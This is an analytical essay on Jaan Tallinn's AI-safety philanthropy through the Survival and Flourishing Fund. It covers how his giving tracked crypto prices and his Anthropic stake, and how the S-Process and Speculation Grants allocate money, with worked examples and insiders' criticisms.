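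The published priorities that Ellen criticised describe the kinds of rules Tallinn would like to see, including liability laws, labelling requirements, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. They are meant to guide applicants and do not address how much he gives in a year. He does not seem to have said anywhere that he raised his donations because he expected powerful AI sooner. He may still have raised them for that reason, but the evidence would have to come from what he did.

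### Which explanation fits which year

Most of the rise in Tallinn's giving came in 2021 and 2023, and no single cause accounts for both.

Cryptocurrency prices explain Tallinn's giving in 2021 and 2022 well. Ether's rise in 2021 made him richer and raised the minimum he had promised to give, so he would probably have given about as much that year even if he had not thought about AI timelines. In 2022 Ether lost about two-thirds of its value, and his giving stayed almost level.

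He also had cash in those years. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and invested again in 2022. Forbes puts his total investment at about $60 million, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. He donated $45 million over the same two years. A donor who thought money would stop being useful by 2024 or 2025 would have had good reason to donate more than he invested, since shares in a new company may take many years to sell. Tallinn also wanted to be heard inside the company, so the investment does not settle what he expected, but it is hard to reconcile with very short timelines.

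The best evidence that AI urgency led Tallinn to give faster comes from 2023, when his giving rose much faster than the pledge required, although Ether had begun the year at about a third of its price a year earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Tallinn told Hsu that it was very clear at the time that this was a big deal, and that society needed time to react. The pause letter and his verdict that Plan A had failed both date from that spring.

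The same events fit another explanation equally well. If Tallinn had lost faith in influencing companies as an investor, he had a reason to give more to charities whether he expected human-level AI in five years or twenty-five. There was also more to fund. ChatGPT brought new people and projects into the field, and the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had been a large donor to AI safety, left some organisations looking for money. SFF's first round of 2023 distributed twice its estimate, which would fit if the applications were better than Tallinn had anticipated, if he had grown more worried, or both, and the yearly totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

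Ether had recovered by 2024, and that year's smaller increase needs no special explanation.

Tallinn has given part of the answer himself. In the 2025 exchange, Ellen pointed out that SFF's grants had grown between 2022 and 2024 but that its evaluators still couldn't make every grant they wanted, although Tallinn seemed rich enough to pay for more. Ellen asked whether liquidity was the reason. Tallinn said it was, and also cited crypto prices and the fact that about half of his philanthropy did not appear on SFF's page. (The half is probably a rough figure, because SFF's list contains about three-quarters of what he reported for 2020 to 2024.) Because he was explaining why the amounts were not larger, his answer is better evidence of what limited his giving than of what increased it.

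His comment about not knowing what to spend the money on suggests a different limit, a shortage of good projects. That doesn't seem to have been the problem at the scale of recent rounds. Applicants were competing hard for SFF's money by 2025, and when the fund simulated an extra $15 million for that year, the Recommenders still had uses for it. But Tallinn was imagining a donor with only two years to spend a fortune, in his case at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He could lack the cash to fund all of this year's good applicants and still not know how to spend his whole fortune within two years.

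The money under Tallinn's name in SFF's rounds stayed roughly level in 2025 and in the 2026 Main Round. If growing urgency had been the main reason for his giving, the total should have kept rising after 2024, because AI systems were improving quickly, even though his pledge no longer gave him a reason to donate. But a donor whose wealth was tied up in shares would show the same pattern however worried he was.

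Crypto prices and the pledge explain 2021 and 2022, worry about AI probably contributed to the increase in 2023, and a lack of cash is the best explanation for the levelling-off since 2024. The evidence for the last explanation is the strongest, because it comes directly from Tallinn and because his wealth and his giving have since diverged so much.

### After the stock market listing

In 2024, the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev estimated Tallinn's wealth at €474 million. If that was right, the $51 million he gave that year was about a tenth of his fortune. The estimate appears in *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), an Äripäev article about a funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion. Tallinn told the newspaper that Metaplanet's percentage stake in Anthropic had shrunk considerably since 2021, as the company issued new shares to other investors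 in several funding rounds.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Forbes puts Tallinn's remaining stake at 1.15%, worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, about 260 times what he had paid. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which made his stake worth roughly $18 billion, and later fell with the market. Forbes estimates his total wealth at just over $20 billion. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) gives €15.5 billion and reports that estimates of his stake differ by billions of euros.

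Tallinn has apparently not yet received much cash from his stake. CzechCrunch reports that his shares are under a lock-up, an agreement that bars existing shareholders from selling for several months after a listing. He may have sold a few before it took effect. Existing shareholders offered 23.6 million shares in the sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, and Anthropic did not disclose who they were. At $83 each, those shares would have raised just under $2 billion. Even if all of them were Tallinn's, which is unlikely, he would have sold only about an eighth of the holding that Forbes describes. It is also unclear whether he sold any in earlier years. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* reports that he declined to comment when CNBC asked about his stake.

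The listing cannot have influenced his 2026 giving much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set the year's budget months before the shares went on sale, and Tallinn's part of the Main Round was close to the previous year's. The clearest change was that SFF added the three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and said it was excited to explore new areas of philanthropy. A donor who was sure that AI would decide everything within two or three years would probably not have spent several million dollars this way, although SFF does connect each of the new subjects to AI. The rounds are small compared with the Main Round, so they are only slight evidence about his timelines.

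In hindsight, waiting has been very profitable. Growth of 260 times in about five years means the money roughly tripled every year. By the earlier formula, giving the $60 million away would have been the better choice only if Tallinn had seen about a two-in-three chance each year that money would come too late. Someone who sold Anthropic shares in 2024 to fund safety work would have given up large gains. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* reports that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold a stake that year for about $1.3 billion, and that the same shares would have been worth roughly $37 billion at the offer price.

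These are the results of one very successful company, and Tallinn could not have known them in 2021. Most start-ups do not grow 260-fold, so a donor who uses Anthropic to estimate the return on waiting will wait too long. Organisations that lacked money in 2022 also can't go back and do that year's work, however much he gives them in 2027.

The lock-up should end in 2027, and he could then raise much larger sums than he has given before. If the share price fell to half the offer price and he sold his stake evenly over ten years, he would raise about $780 million a year before tax. That is fifteen times his donations in 2024 and not far below his upper guess for current worldwide spending on AI safety. At that scale, the shortage of things to buy, which he mentioned in 2025 as a hypothetical problem, would become real.

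Miljand says he has been trying to work out how to use the proceeds for the good of humanity. Tallinn has not announced what he will do with them. Once Tallinn can sell, a lack of cash will no longer explain flat giving. His donations in the following year or two should be better evidence of his timelines than the totals for 2020 to 2024.

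## Deciding who gets the money: the S-Process

The Recommenders read the applications for Tallinn and argue with one another. He then decides how far he trusts each of them, instead of giving them fixed budgets. This saves him a good deal of time and lets him make the final decision, but the process is slow.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, has served as a Recommender four times. He says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the core process has not changed since his first round, in the second half of 2021, except that SFF has added a preliminary stage for sorting applications. His detailed account of that first round is therefore still a good guide.

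### From the application to the last meeting

Organisations can apply at any time of year through an online form, and SFF holds late applications until the next round. An application normally needs a Speculation Grant to enter the round, although a Recommender can add an application that lacks one.

In 2021 Tallinn drew up a list of possible Recommenders, asked who was willing, and chose the final six partly at random. He wanted a range of opinions and a mix of new and returning Recommenders. SFF now invites people from a list that it makes with the Funders. Usually three to six of the six to twelve Recommenders have served before, according to a reply under the essay *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*. For example, three of the nine Recommenders SFF named for 2025 were also on its 2024 list.

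The Recommenders look through the applications and declare any conflicts of interest, and at the first meeting they vote on each one. A Recommender with a conflict may answer questions about the applicant but cannot otherwise join the discussion or fund the applicant. Mowshowitz had to stand aside in 2021 when the group considered Lightcone Infrastructure, and he thinks this cost the organisation a decent amount of money. The loss is usually limited, because another Recommender can fund the applicant instead.

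The 2021 group held four meetings of several hours each, one of them optional. Between meetings the Recommenders investigated applicants, wrote notes and talked to some of the organisations. The software showed where their valuations differed most, and they voted on which disagreements to discuss. They could change their valuations until the software locked them late in the last meeting.

### What the Recommenders and the Funder enter

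Recommenders draw a marginal value function for each applicant rather than proposing a grant of a particular size. This curve shows how much the next dollar is worth, given what the applicant has already received. In 2021, Recommenders drew each curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and how far the line between those two points bent. Multiplying all of one Recommender's values by ten has no effect on the result, because the program only compares that Recommender's values with one another.

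The Recommenders also drew a curve for an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for keeping the money until a later round.

Tallinn draws the same kind of curve for each Recommender. After reviewing the Recommenders' notes and discussions, he enters how much he values the first dollar a Recommender directs and how quickly that value falls as the Recommender directs more.

The program then hands out the budget $1,000 at a time. At each step it finds the Recommender whose next $1,000 is worth most to Tallinn, and gives the money to the applicant whose next $1,000 is worth most to that Recommender. After each step it updates all the values, counting everything the applicant has already received, whoever directed it. In the last round of 2019, evaluators still worked with such functions in a spreadsheet, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations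 announcement*.

### An invented round

Suppose Tallinn has $300,000 and two Recommenders, Ann and Ben. A research laboratory, a policy group and a summer school have applied. All the curves are straight lines:

| | Laboratory | Policy group | Summer school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: value of the first dollar | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ann: amount at which the value reaches zero | $200,000 | $160,000 | none |
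| Ben: value of the first dollar | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Ben: amount at which the value reaches zero | $250,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

Tallinn gives the first dollar through either Recommender a value of 10. The value of each additional dollar falls to zero at $400,000 for Ann and at $200,000 for Ben. Because it falls twice as fast for Ben, the program sends $2,000 through Ann for every $1,000 it sends through Ben.

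Ann's first $40,000 goes to the laboratory. At that point the laboratory's next dollar is worth 8 to her, the same as the policy group's first, and she divides the rest of her money evenly between them. All of Ben's money goes to the summer school. When the $300,000 runs out, the laboratory has $120,000, the policy group $80,000 and the summer school $100,000.

Ann thinks the summer school is worthless, but it still gets a third of the budget. Four more Recommenders who agreed with her could not block the grant, and could reduce it only if Tallinn moved money from Ben to them. If Tallinn trusted Ben less, so that the value of giving Ben more money reached zero at $100,000, Ben would direct $60,000 and the summer school would receive all of it.

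Ben also likes the laboratory. If he were the only Recommender and had $100,000 to spend, he would give it about $19,000 and the summer school the rest. Because Ann has already funded the laboratory, all of Ben's money goes to the summer school. Mowshowitz found this the most tempting place to be strategic, because when several Recommenders like the same applicant, whoever funds it has less left for their other favourites. He says everyone in his round tried to play honestly.

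The example also shows why no applicant has to reach a fixed score. With a budget of $60,000 or less, the policy group would get nothing, because all of Ann's money would go to the laboratory. Above that, its grant grows gradually with the budget. Raising the budget from $300,000 to $330,000 would add $10,000 to each of the three grants. An applicant who receives nothing one year might receive something the next without having improved, because the budget is larger or the competition weaker.

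In Mowshowitz's first round the result was nevertheless close to pass or fail. The round had $9.6 million to give away, and he says any of the Recommenders would have returned a substantial part of the full sum. An applicant that seemed better than "hold" to one Recommender could get most of the money it could use. He wrote in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that he saw many more good opportunities by 2024 than in 2021, and in 2026 he would happily have spent vastly more than the round had. This is one person's judgement, but it supports the idea that Tallinn gave more partly because there was more to fund.

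### How much one supporter can do

SFF says that the system generally favours things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over things that every Recommender is excited to fund. In 2025, for example, SFF recommended $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio, although at least two Recommenders asked it to state publicly that they did not endorse the grant.

SFF divided the Recommenders into three tracks that year, and 33 of the 88 entries on the full list received money from only one track. Each track had several Recommenders, so fewer than 33 entries may have depended on just one person. The biggest organisations usually had wider support.

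Support can be narrow because a Recommender had a conflict of interest, not because the others were unimpressed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1,561,000 through the Freedom Track and only $46,000 through the Main Track. Its president, Nate Soares, was a Main Track Recommender and would have had to recuse himself, which probably explains part of the difference.

As a counterweight, SFF also averaged all the Recommenders' curves in 2025, weighting each person equally, and treated the result as an extra participant called the Synthetic Mean Recommender. This average favours applicants that many people like moderately, and it directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI and $431,000 of the $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

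Besides adjusting the final amounts, Tallinn can pay for something that the process did not recommend, if he learned about it during the round.

Mowshowitz's main worry about the method was that a Recommender who thinks a project harmful cannot record that judgment. Useless and dangerous projects both get a zero, and another Recommender can fund either. In 2021 the rules allowed a single objector to keep a grant off the public list, though SFF's donors would still have paid it. Mowshowitz disliked this because silence would then have looked like approval, and the six Recommenders agreed unanimously to give up the option. SFF now publishes the grant and marks it with one asterisk for a single objector or two for more. This is more open but does not block the grant. Mowshowitz proposed letting Recommenders enter negative numbers that everyone else could see.

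### Tracks, themes and the calendar

SFF ran two rounds a year until 2023. Since then it has run one main round a year, with a separate round for chip controls in 2024 and three theme rounds in 2026. An organisation that misses a deadline may now have to wait a year for the next round instead of six months.

The main rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 each had three tracks. The Freedom Track is for finding ways to keep AI from concentrating power in governments, companies or anywhere else. The Fairness Track is for finding ways to use AI to help people who have little power. The Main Track covers those aims and everything else. The Main Track has six Recommenders and the other two have three each.

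Recommenders on every track can fund any applicant in the round, so the tracks are not strictly separate budgets. In 2025 SFF expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to distribute $2–4 million each. The Freedom Track's Recommenders directed $13.99 million and the Fairness Track's $1.8 million, while the Main Track's directed $14.97 million. That is about $4.7 million per Recommender on the Freedom Track, $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. Part of the gap may come from how many projects each group wanted to support, but how much Tallinn trusted each group must explain a lot of it. In 2021 the Recommender who directed the most money directed only about twice as much as the one who directed the least, excluding money that went to "hold".

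Theme rounds are more separate. Climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement each have their own Recommenders, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and nobody else evaluates the applications. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the themes are meant for work that may not have found support in earlier rounds. That was true of animal welfare. Mowshowitz wrote after the 2021 round that no animal charities had applied, and that he would have considered any that did irrelevant to the fund's purpose.

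SFF expected the three themes to receive 30% of its 2026 money, but the Main Round then exceeded its estimate. If the themes match their own estimates, they will receive between 9% and 16% of everything SFF distributes for the year, and between 15% and 26% of the money under Tallinn's name.

The share of his money that goes to AI safety will therefore fall, though by less than these figures suggest. SFF is particularly interested in climate and animal projects that involve AI, and it presents human self-enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with AI. Earlier rounds also funded work outside AI safety. In 2025, SecureBio and its sister project SecureDNA, which work on biological threats, together received $2.25 million, about 7% of the total. The themes don't seem to have taken money from AI safety work so far, since Tallinn's part of the Main Round stayed level.

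### Why a round takes so long

SFF allows six to eight months for a round, and payment comes after that. The S-Process itself does not need that much time. Applications for the second round of 2021 were due on 23 August, and payment was planned for the end of November, a little over three months later, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021).

The 2026 Main Round had a deadline of 22 April. SFF expected to announce the results in September and pay the grants by the end of the year, so applicants could wait five to eight months for the money. The theme rounds had deadlines between 10 June and 8 July, and SFF expects to pay their grants by the end of March 2027. A climate charity that applied on the day of its deadline could wait more than nine months.

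Evaluation takes up very little of this time. SFF told its 2026 Recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, less than one working week, which they fit around other jobs. Speculators also have two weeks after the deadline to let more applications into the round, and the Recommenders then need several meetings to compare their opinions.

Recommenders had finished most of their work by July, but Tallinn and Moskovitz still had to decide how much to give and whom to trust with it, and the results were not due until September. Legal checks and payments to fiscal sponsors or companies abroad come after that. Hiring more Recommenders would shorten only part of the process.

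If a donor sees a 25% chance each year that money will come too late, as in the earlier example, taking five months to decide on a grant loses about 11% of its value. Funding the wrong project would lose much more, so the S-Process is probably worth some delay if it picks better projects. But it is an odd choice for a donor who expects only two or three years of useful giving, unless most of the money can go out earlier another way.

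### Criticism from inside the rounds

The most common complaint is that there are too many applications for the people reading them. There were about 120 in the 2025 round and 200 in 2026. A Recommender who spent all 30 hours reading the 2026 applications would have nine minutes for each. Zach, a Main Track Recommender who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), says SFF asked him to spend one hour scoring his interest in 150 to 200 of them, or about 20 seconds each. He read none of the applications in full and often saw colleagues working from AI summaries. Mowshowitz spent several times the expected 30 hours in some rounds. In 2026 he felt short of time even though he had evaluated many of the applicants before, and he says the process was clearly breaking down.

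Ethan, who runs SFC, the company that operates the rounds, replied to Zach that Recommenders only had to skim the full list and form opinions on 50 applicants, and that they divided the deeper investigations between them. Apart from the extra skimming, he said, the required work was the same as the year before. His reply answers the claim that everyone had to evaluate everything, but 50 applicants in 30 hours is still only 36 minutes each, before any meetings. Mowshowitz described the effect of this kind of pressure in his 2021 account, in which some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants with remarkably little behind them. He suggested that SFF hire people to investigate applicants before the Recommenders start. SFF has since added a preliminary stage that partly addresses the problem, though by his account the pressure has grown faster than the help.

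Another weakness of the curves is that an applicant who persuades a Recommender it could use more money will usually get more, even if its work is no better. In the invented round, suppose the policy group convinces Ann that it could use up to $320,000 instead of $160,000. She values its first dollar as much as before, but her curve now falls half as fast. The policy group's grant rises from $80,000 to about $107,000, and the laboratory's grant falls by the same amount.

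Mowshowitz therefore listed asking for lots of money, and having a credible story about how to spend it, among the things that help an applicant most. He worried that this would push charities to grow beyond the size at which they work well. SFF was already planning in 2021 to let Recommenders draw any curve that falls steadily. This would help if Recommenders knew how to set the curve, since they could then value the first $160,000 highly and the rest very little.

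Zach found that some Recommenders in 2026 did not. One experienced colleague had entered curves with zero value for money beyond $1.7 million for every applicant, and changed some of them when Zach objected. Someone who thought he might be that colleague replied that the limit made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

Personal networks also help applicants. Mowshowitz thought that people who knew the Recommenders were more likely to know about the fund and to understand what it wanted. Recommenders had too little time to investigate strangers, so they relied on their own existing opinion of an applicant or on a friend's. In Mowshowitz's round, most of the money went to applications that named effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, in their titles. SFF had no formal connection with the movement, but most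 of the Recommenders thought in its terms.

Since then SFF has brought in Recommenders from other fields through the special tracks and themes, and has let them invite organisations to apply. But new Recommenders have only as much influence as Tallinn gives them, so the Fairness Track's three Recommenders directed only about 5% of the money in 2025. The theme rounds may change more, since their Recommenders don't compete with anyone from the Main Round.

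The essay comparing the method with a foundation says the panel changes every year, so nobody follows an organisation from one round to the next or can promise it anything. The reply beneath it points out that some Recommenders return, and that SFC's staff and 30 to 40 Speculators stay from year to year. This continuity preserves knowledge, but a Speculator still can't commit Tallinn to a grant in next year's round. Habryka, who helped develop the S-Process, thinks it helps that the group has no shared reputation to protect. He argues that a foundation's staff tend to present a united front to the donor, while Recommenders with different views criticise one another's choices in front of Tallinn.

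Zach also complained about lost notes, software faults and an application form so long that it discourages good projects from applying. Ethan found four damaged notes in the records and offered to restore them. He defended the form's length, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications, which would take attention from the serious ones.

These criticisms come from a few people who chose to write, so other Recommenders may have been happier. The critics also don't think the grants are bad. Zach guesses that SFF's choices achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and Mowshowitz's overall opinion is still positive.

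Habryka has now built a competing version. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform with four main application questions and a new round every three months. Evaluators need not look at every application, and the platform has no tracks and does not require a Speculation Grant. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which pays them for their time but also gives them a reason to want to direct more. Tallinn promised $10 million for the first round if other donors contributed another $10 million.

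## Paying before the round decides: Speculation Grants

An applicant to the 2026 Main Round could wait five to eight months for money. A Speculation Grant can arrive in about five weeks, because a single Speculator can approve it before the round's evaluation. Tallinn pays for all these grants. The Speculators are volunteers who gain or lose influence over where his money goes.

### From the request to the payment

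Organisations apply for a Speculation Grant and the next round with the same form, because the round will still have to evaluate the application. Any Speculator can then approve a grant, although SFF expects Speculators to tell one another what they have decided.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a decision on a Speculation Grant could come as soon as a week after the request, but it doesn't promise a date. In March 2026 it told applicants that most hear back within a few weeks to a month. Speculators sometimes prefer to wait until the application deadline to see who else has applied. They have two weeks after the deadline to approve grants that count for that round, so the cutoff for the 2026 Main Round was 6 May.

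Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement for 2026. Charities usually wait about 20 business days, but checks by the donor-advised fund can add one to three months. Companies go through background checks that take about as long. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) told applicants to the previous year's round to expect three weeks to three months, so either payments have become faster or the newer estimate is more optimistic.

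Two months from application to payment is probably typical for a Speculation Grant. An organisation that applied to the 2026 Main Round on the last day, and got a Speculator's approval on the last day for approvals, could expect its advance in early June. Grants from the round itself were not due until between September and the end of the year.

Organisations that need money just after a deadline have a worse chance of getting a Speculation Grant, because Speculators get budget back only after a round has valued their grants. A grant approved for a Main Round applicant on 6 May 2026 would count that autumn, but one approved on 7 May would wait for the next Main Round, probably in 2027. A Speculator who helps an organisation in June may therefore tie up part of a budget for more than a year. SFF says that applicants generally have the best chance while a round is open.

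### What the round deducts

If a Speculator has advanced Y dollars and the round then recommends Z dollars in total, SFF recommends a further payment of

max(0, Z − Y)

Suppose a Speculator advanced an organisation $50,000. If the round then recommends $120,000, the organisation receives another $70,000, for the same total it would have received without the advance. If the round recommends only $30,000, the organisation receives nothing more but keeps the whole $50,000, and SFF does not deduct the extra $20,000 from a later round.

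The organisation always receives the larger of its Speculation Grant and the amount the round recommends. Its only risk is to its reputation, which SFF warns may suffer if the round's evaluators think poorly of the grant.

Both cases occurred in the 2025 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Speculators had awarded $200,000 to the AI Policy Institute, and the round recommended $1,635,000, which left $1,435,000 to pay. Speculators had awarded $520,000 to the Secure AI Project, and the round recommended $383,000, so the project received nothing further but ended up with $137,000 more than if it had waited.

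When a Speculation Grant is larger than the amount the round recommends, Tallinn pays the difference. SFF puts this cost at $0.59 million for 2025, less than 2% of the round. Seven organisations on the published list account for the whole sum, so it seems to exclude grants to applicants for whom the round recommended nothing. There were about 120 applications, and the list has 88 entries. If the roughly 32 others had each received $20,000 to $40,000 from a Speculator, the true cost would be $0.6 million to $1.3 million higher.

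### How a Speculator's budget grows or shrinks

To give Speculators a reason to be careful with somebody else's money, SFF keeps an internal record of each Speculation Grant, called an impact future, and settles it after the round. To settle it, SFF adjusts a spreadsheet entry that shows how much the Speculator may still recommend, and no money changes hands.

SFF explains the calculation with a fictional Speculator, Alice, who has a budget of $200,000. She approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. After the round, SFF reruns the S-Process simulation to find out how much the Recommenders valued that $50,000. It measures the value in "first dollars", where the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1 and every other dollar counts for less. Alice's grant is worth $33,000 in first dollars.

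Tallinn then chooses a settlement budget, the total that SFF will hand back to all the Speculators whose grants are under evaluation. (He can also leave the choice to the S-Process.) SFF divides it in proportion to the value of the grants:

normaliser = settlement budget ÷ total value of all the grants in first dollars

In SFF's example the normaliser is 3, so Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and her new budget is

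$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000

If every other grant was also worth 66 cents on the dollar, a normaliser of 3 means that the settlement budget was about twice the amount advanced, not three times. Alice would have broken even with a normaliser of about 1.5.

The total of the existing budgets changes by the settlement budget minus the sum advanced, regardless of how well the individual grants did. For example, a second invented Speculator, Bob, also advanced $50,000, but the Recommenders thought less of his choice and valued it at $11,000.

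| Settlement budget | Normaliser | Change in Alice's budget | Change in Bob's budget | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 1.36 | −$5,000 | −$35,000 | −$40,000 |
| $100,000 | 2.27 | +$25,000 | −$25,000 | 0 |
| $132,000 | 3.00 | +$49,000 | −$17,000 | +$32,000 |

When the settlement budget equals the $100,000 advanced, Alice gains exactly what Bob loses. If Tallinn sets it lower, Alice loses some of her influence even though she made the better grant. The programme can grow through settlement only if he puts back more than the Speculators took out, so he decides its size each round and the Recommenders decide how to share it.

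### What this rewards

The surest way for a Speculator to gain budget is to guess which applicants the next panel of Recommenders will like. If the panel has good judgement, this is useful because it gets money sooner to applicants the panel would have chosen anyway. But Speculators get no credit for being right when the panel is wrong. They also gain nothing if a project they backed turns out well three years later, because SFF settles the impact future within months.

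It also favours small grants. Suppose the Recommenders think an applicant's first dollar is worth $1 and that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000. An advance of $10,000 is then worth $9,750, or 97.5 cents per dollar, while an advance of $100,000 is worth only 75 cents per dollar. With a normaliser of 1.2, the small grant would slightly increase the Speculator's budget and the large one would reduce it by $10,000.

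SFF still lets Speculators spend their budgets on things that the Recommenders are unlikely to value. Aaronson seems to have planned to do so in January 2022, when he gave his blog's readers a week to suggest small, little-known charities. He named gifted education in mathematics and science, endangered species, neglected approaches to climate change and cheap ways to prevent pandemics. He did not plan to focus on AI risk because others at SFF already covered it.

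One list published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund shows that the round could recommend far less for such choices than a Speculator had granted. AddisCoder, which teaches programming to students in Ethiopia, and the foundation of the Maine School of Science and Mathematics each had a Speculation Grant of $30,000 and a recommendation of $5,000. SFF does not name the Speculators who approved these grants, so they may not have been Aaronson's. Whoever approved them probably lost most of the budget they had used. If only the recommended $5,000 counted, and at full value, a normaliser of 3 would have returned $15,000 of each $30,000.

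A reader raised a more alarming possibility when the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum. A project could be harmful on balance but have a 10% chance of impressing the Recommenders more than all the other Speculation Grants together. A Speculator who backed it would win most of the settlement budget if it did impress them, and would otherwise lose only the cost of the grant, since an impact future does not seem able to fall below zero. The reader added that it takes only one reckless Speculator to fund such a project, and that this person has even more reason to do so if all the others refuse.

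The flaw is real, and Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the S-Process itself, in which a Recommender cannot value a harmful project below zero. But the reader's bet succeeds only if the Recommenders also overlook the danger after reading the same application and discussing it with one another. Winning the bet also brings only a larger budget for giving away someone else's money. Speculators are more likely to be too cautious, because one who wants to keep a budget will mostly back organisations that did well in earlier rounds.

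A Speculator may also be a Recommender. Five of the nine Recommenders SFF named for 2025 were on its public list of Speculators that February. When the simulation calculates the value of a Speculator's own grant, SFF removes that person's opinions, but not those of their friends and colleagues.

Speculators' own organisations also apply. In 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure, where Habryka works, received $150,000 in Speculation Grants, and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $215,000. Both men are Speculators, but nothing suggests that either approved a grant to his own organisation. SFF's public description has no rule against Speculators approving such grants, though its instructions to them may.

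### From $4 million to $20 million

The programme was new when Aaronson joined in January 2022 with his $200,000, and its combined budget was $4 million at first. SFF later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that about 20 Speculators had about $10 million between them. The post is undated, but SFF was still running two rounds a year, so it dates from 2023 or earlier. By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with about $20 million between them.

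| | Speculators | Combined budget | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | perhaps 20 | $4 million | perhaps $200,000 |
| 2023 or earlier | about 20 | about $10 million | about $500,000 |
| February 2025 | about 40 | about $20 million | about $500,000 |

If the first row is right, the programme grew at first because each person could give more, and later because SFF invited more people. Growth from new invitations does not depend on the settlement budget, since each new Speculator comes with a new allowance. SFF says the typical budget is $400,000. If the 20 or so newcomers all started with that much, they account for $8 million of the last $10 million in growth, and the original group's budgets grew only from about $500,000 to about $600,000 each.

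SFF does not seem to have published a later figure. In June 2026 its description of the programme was still dated February 2025. A reply to the essay comparing the S-Process with a foundation mentioned 30 to 40 Speculators, which suggests the number has not grown much since.

The $20 million is the most Speculators could approve, and they use much less. Their grants to the organisations on SFF's 2025 list came to $7.67 million. Even including grants to unsuccessful applicants, they probably spent less than half of their combined budget on that round.

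### How the grant became an entry ticket

The programme began as an option for organisations that needed money quickly. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022), applicants could request a Speculation Grant if they applied at least a week before the deadline, and each Speculator who approved could give them at most $200,000. Other applicants went straight into the round.

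According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), that year's round was the first to require applicants to request a Speculation Grant, and it considered only those to whom a Speculator had awarded one. Applicants had to fill in three forms, and SFF discarded applications that came without a request. Since 2025, they have filled in a single form, which makes the request automatically.

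SFF now says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant. That figure covers only evaluated applications, so it doesn't show an applicant's chance of success or how many people Speculators turned away. It also can't describe the years before 2024. Only six of the 28 recommended applicants had a Speculation Grant in SFF's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2022), and 11 of 30 had one in its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023).

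The table adds up the grants on SFF's lists to show how the change affected the amounts. The figures for the second round of 2023 leave out organisations that are listed only because of Lightspeed Grants. The last column shows the money Speculators awarded to the listed organisations beyond the amounts judged right in the round.

| Round | Entries | With a Speculation Grant | Median grant | Total awarded early | Share of the round's money | Awarded beyond the recommendation |
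|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, second half | 28 | 6 | $50,000 | $0.67 million | 7% | under $0.01 million |
| 2023, first half | 30 | 11 | $155,000 | $2.17 million | 10% | $0.20 million |
| 2023, second half | 36 | 12 | $262,500 | $3.70 million | about 30% | $1.73 million |
| 2024 | 80 | 71 | $20,000 | $4.84 million | 24% | $0.85 million |
| 2025 | 88 | 82 | $40,000 | $7.67 million | 22% | $0.59 million |

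In the last round before the new rule, Speculators backed 12 organisations, usually with six-figure sums. A year later they backed six times as many with only $1.1 million more in total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists 21 Speculation Grants of exactly $10,000 for 2024. SFF had told Speculators to review applications as normal, but a $10,000 grant to Longview Philanthropy, which was then recommended for $522,000, looks like a way to let an applicant in.

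Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, is one example of the change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $490,000 in Speculation Grants to Apollo in the second round of 2023. In 2024, Apollo received $10,000 early, and the remaining $241,000 of its recommendation came through the round.

The new rule gives Speculators good reason to behave like this. An application normally needs a grant to enter the round, a small grant qualifies it as well as a large one, and the settlement rule also favors small grants. At $10,000 each, Speculators could admit 200 applicants for $2 million, a tenth of their combined budgets.

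### How much speed is left

There were nine Speculation Grants of $100,000 or more in the first round of 2023, eight in the second, 11 in 2024 and 24 in 2025. These larger grants made up about 70% of the programme's money in both 2024 and 2025. The largest was $1,120,000 in 2024 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws. That is more than twice the average Speculator's budget, so several Speculators presumably contributed.

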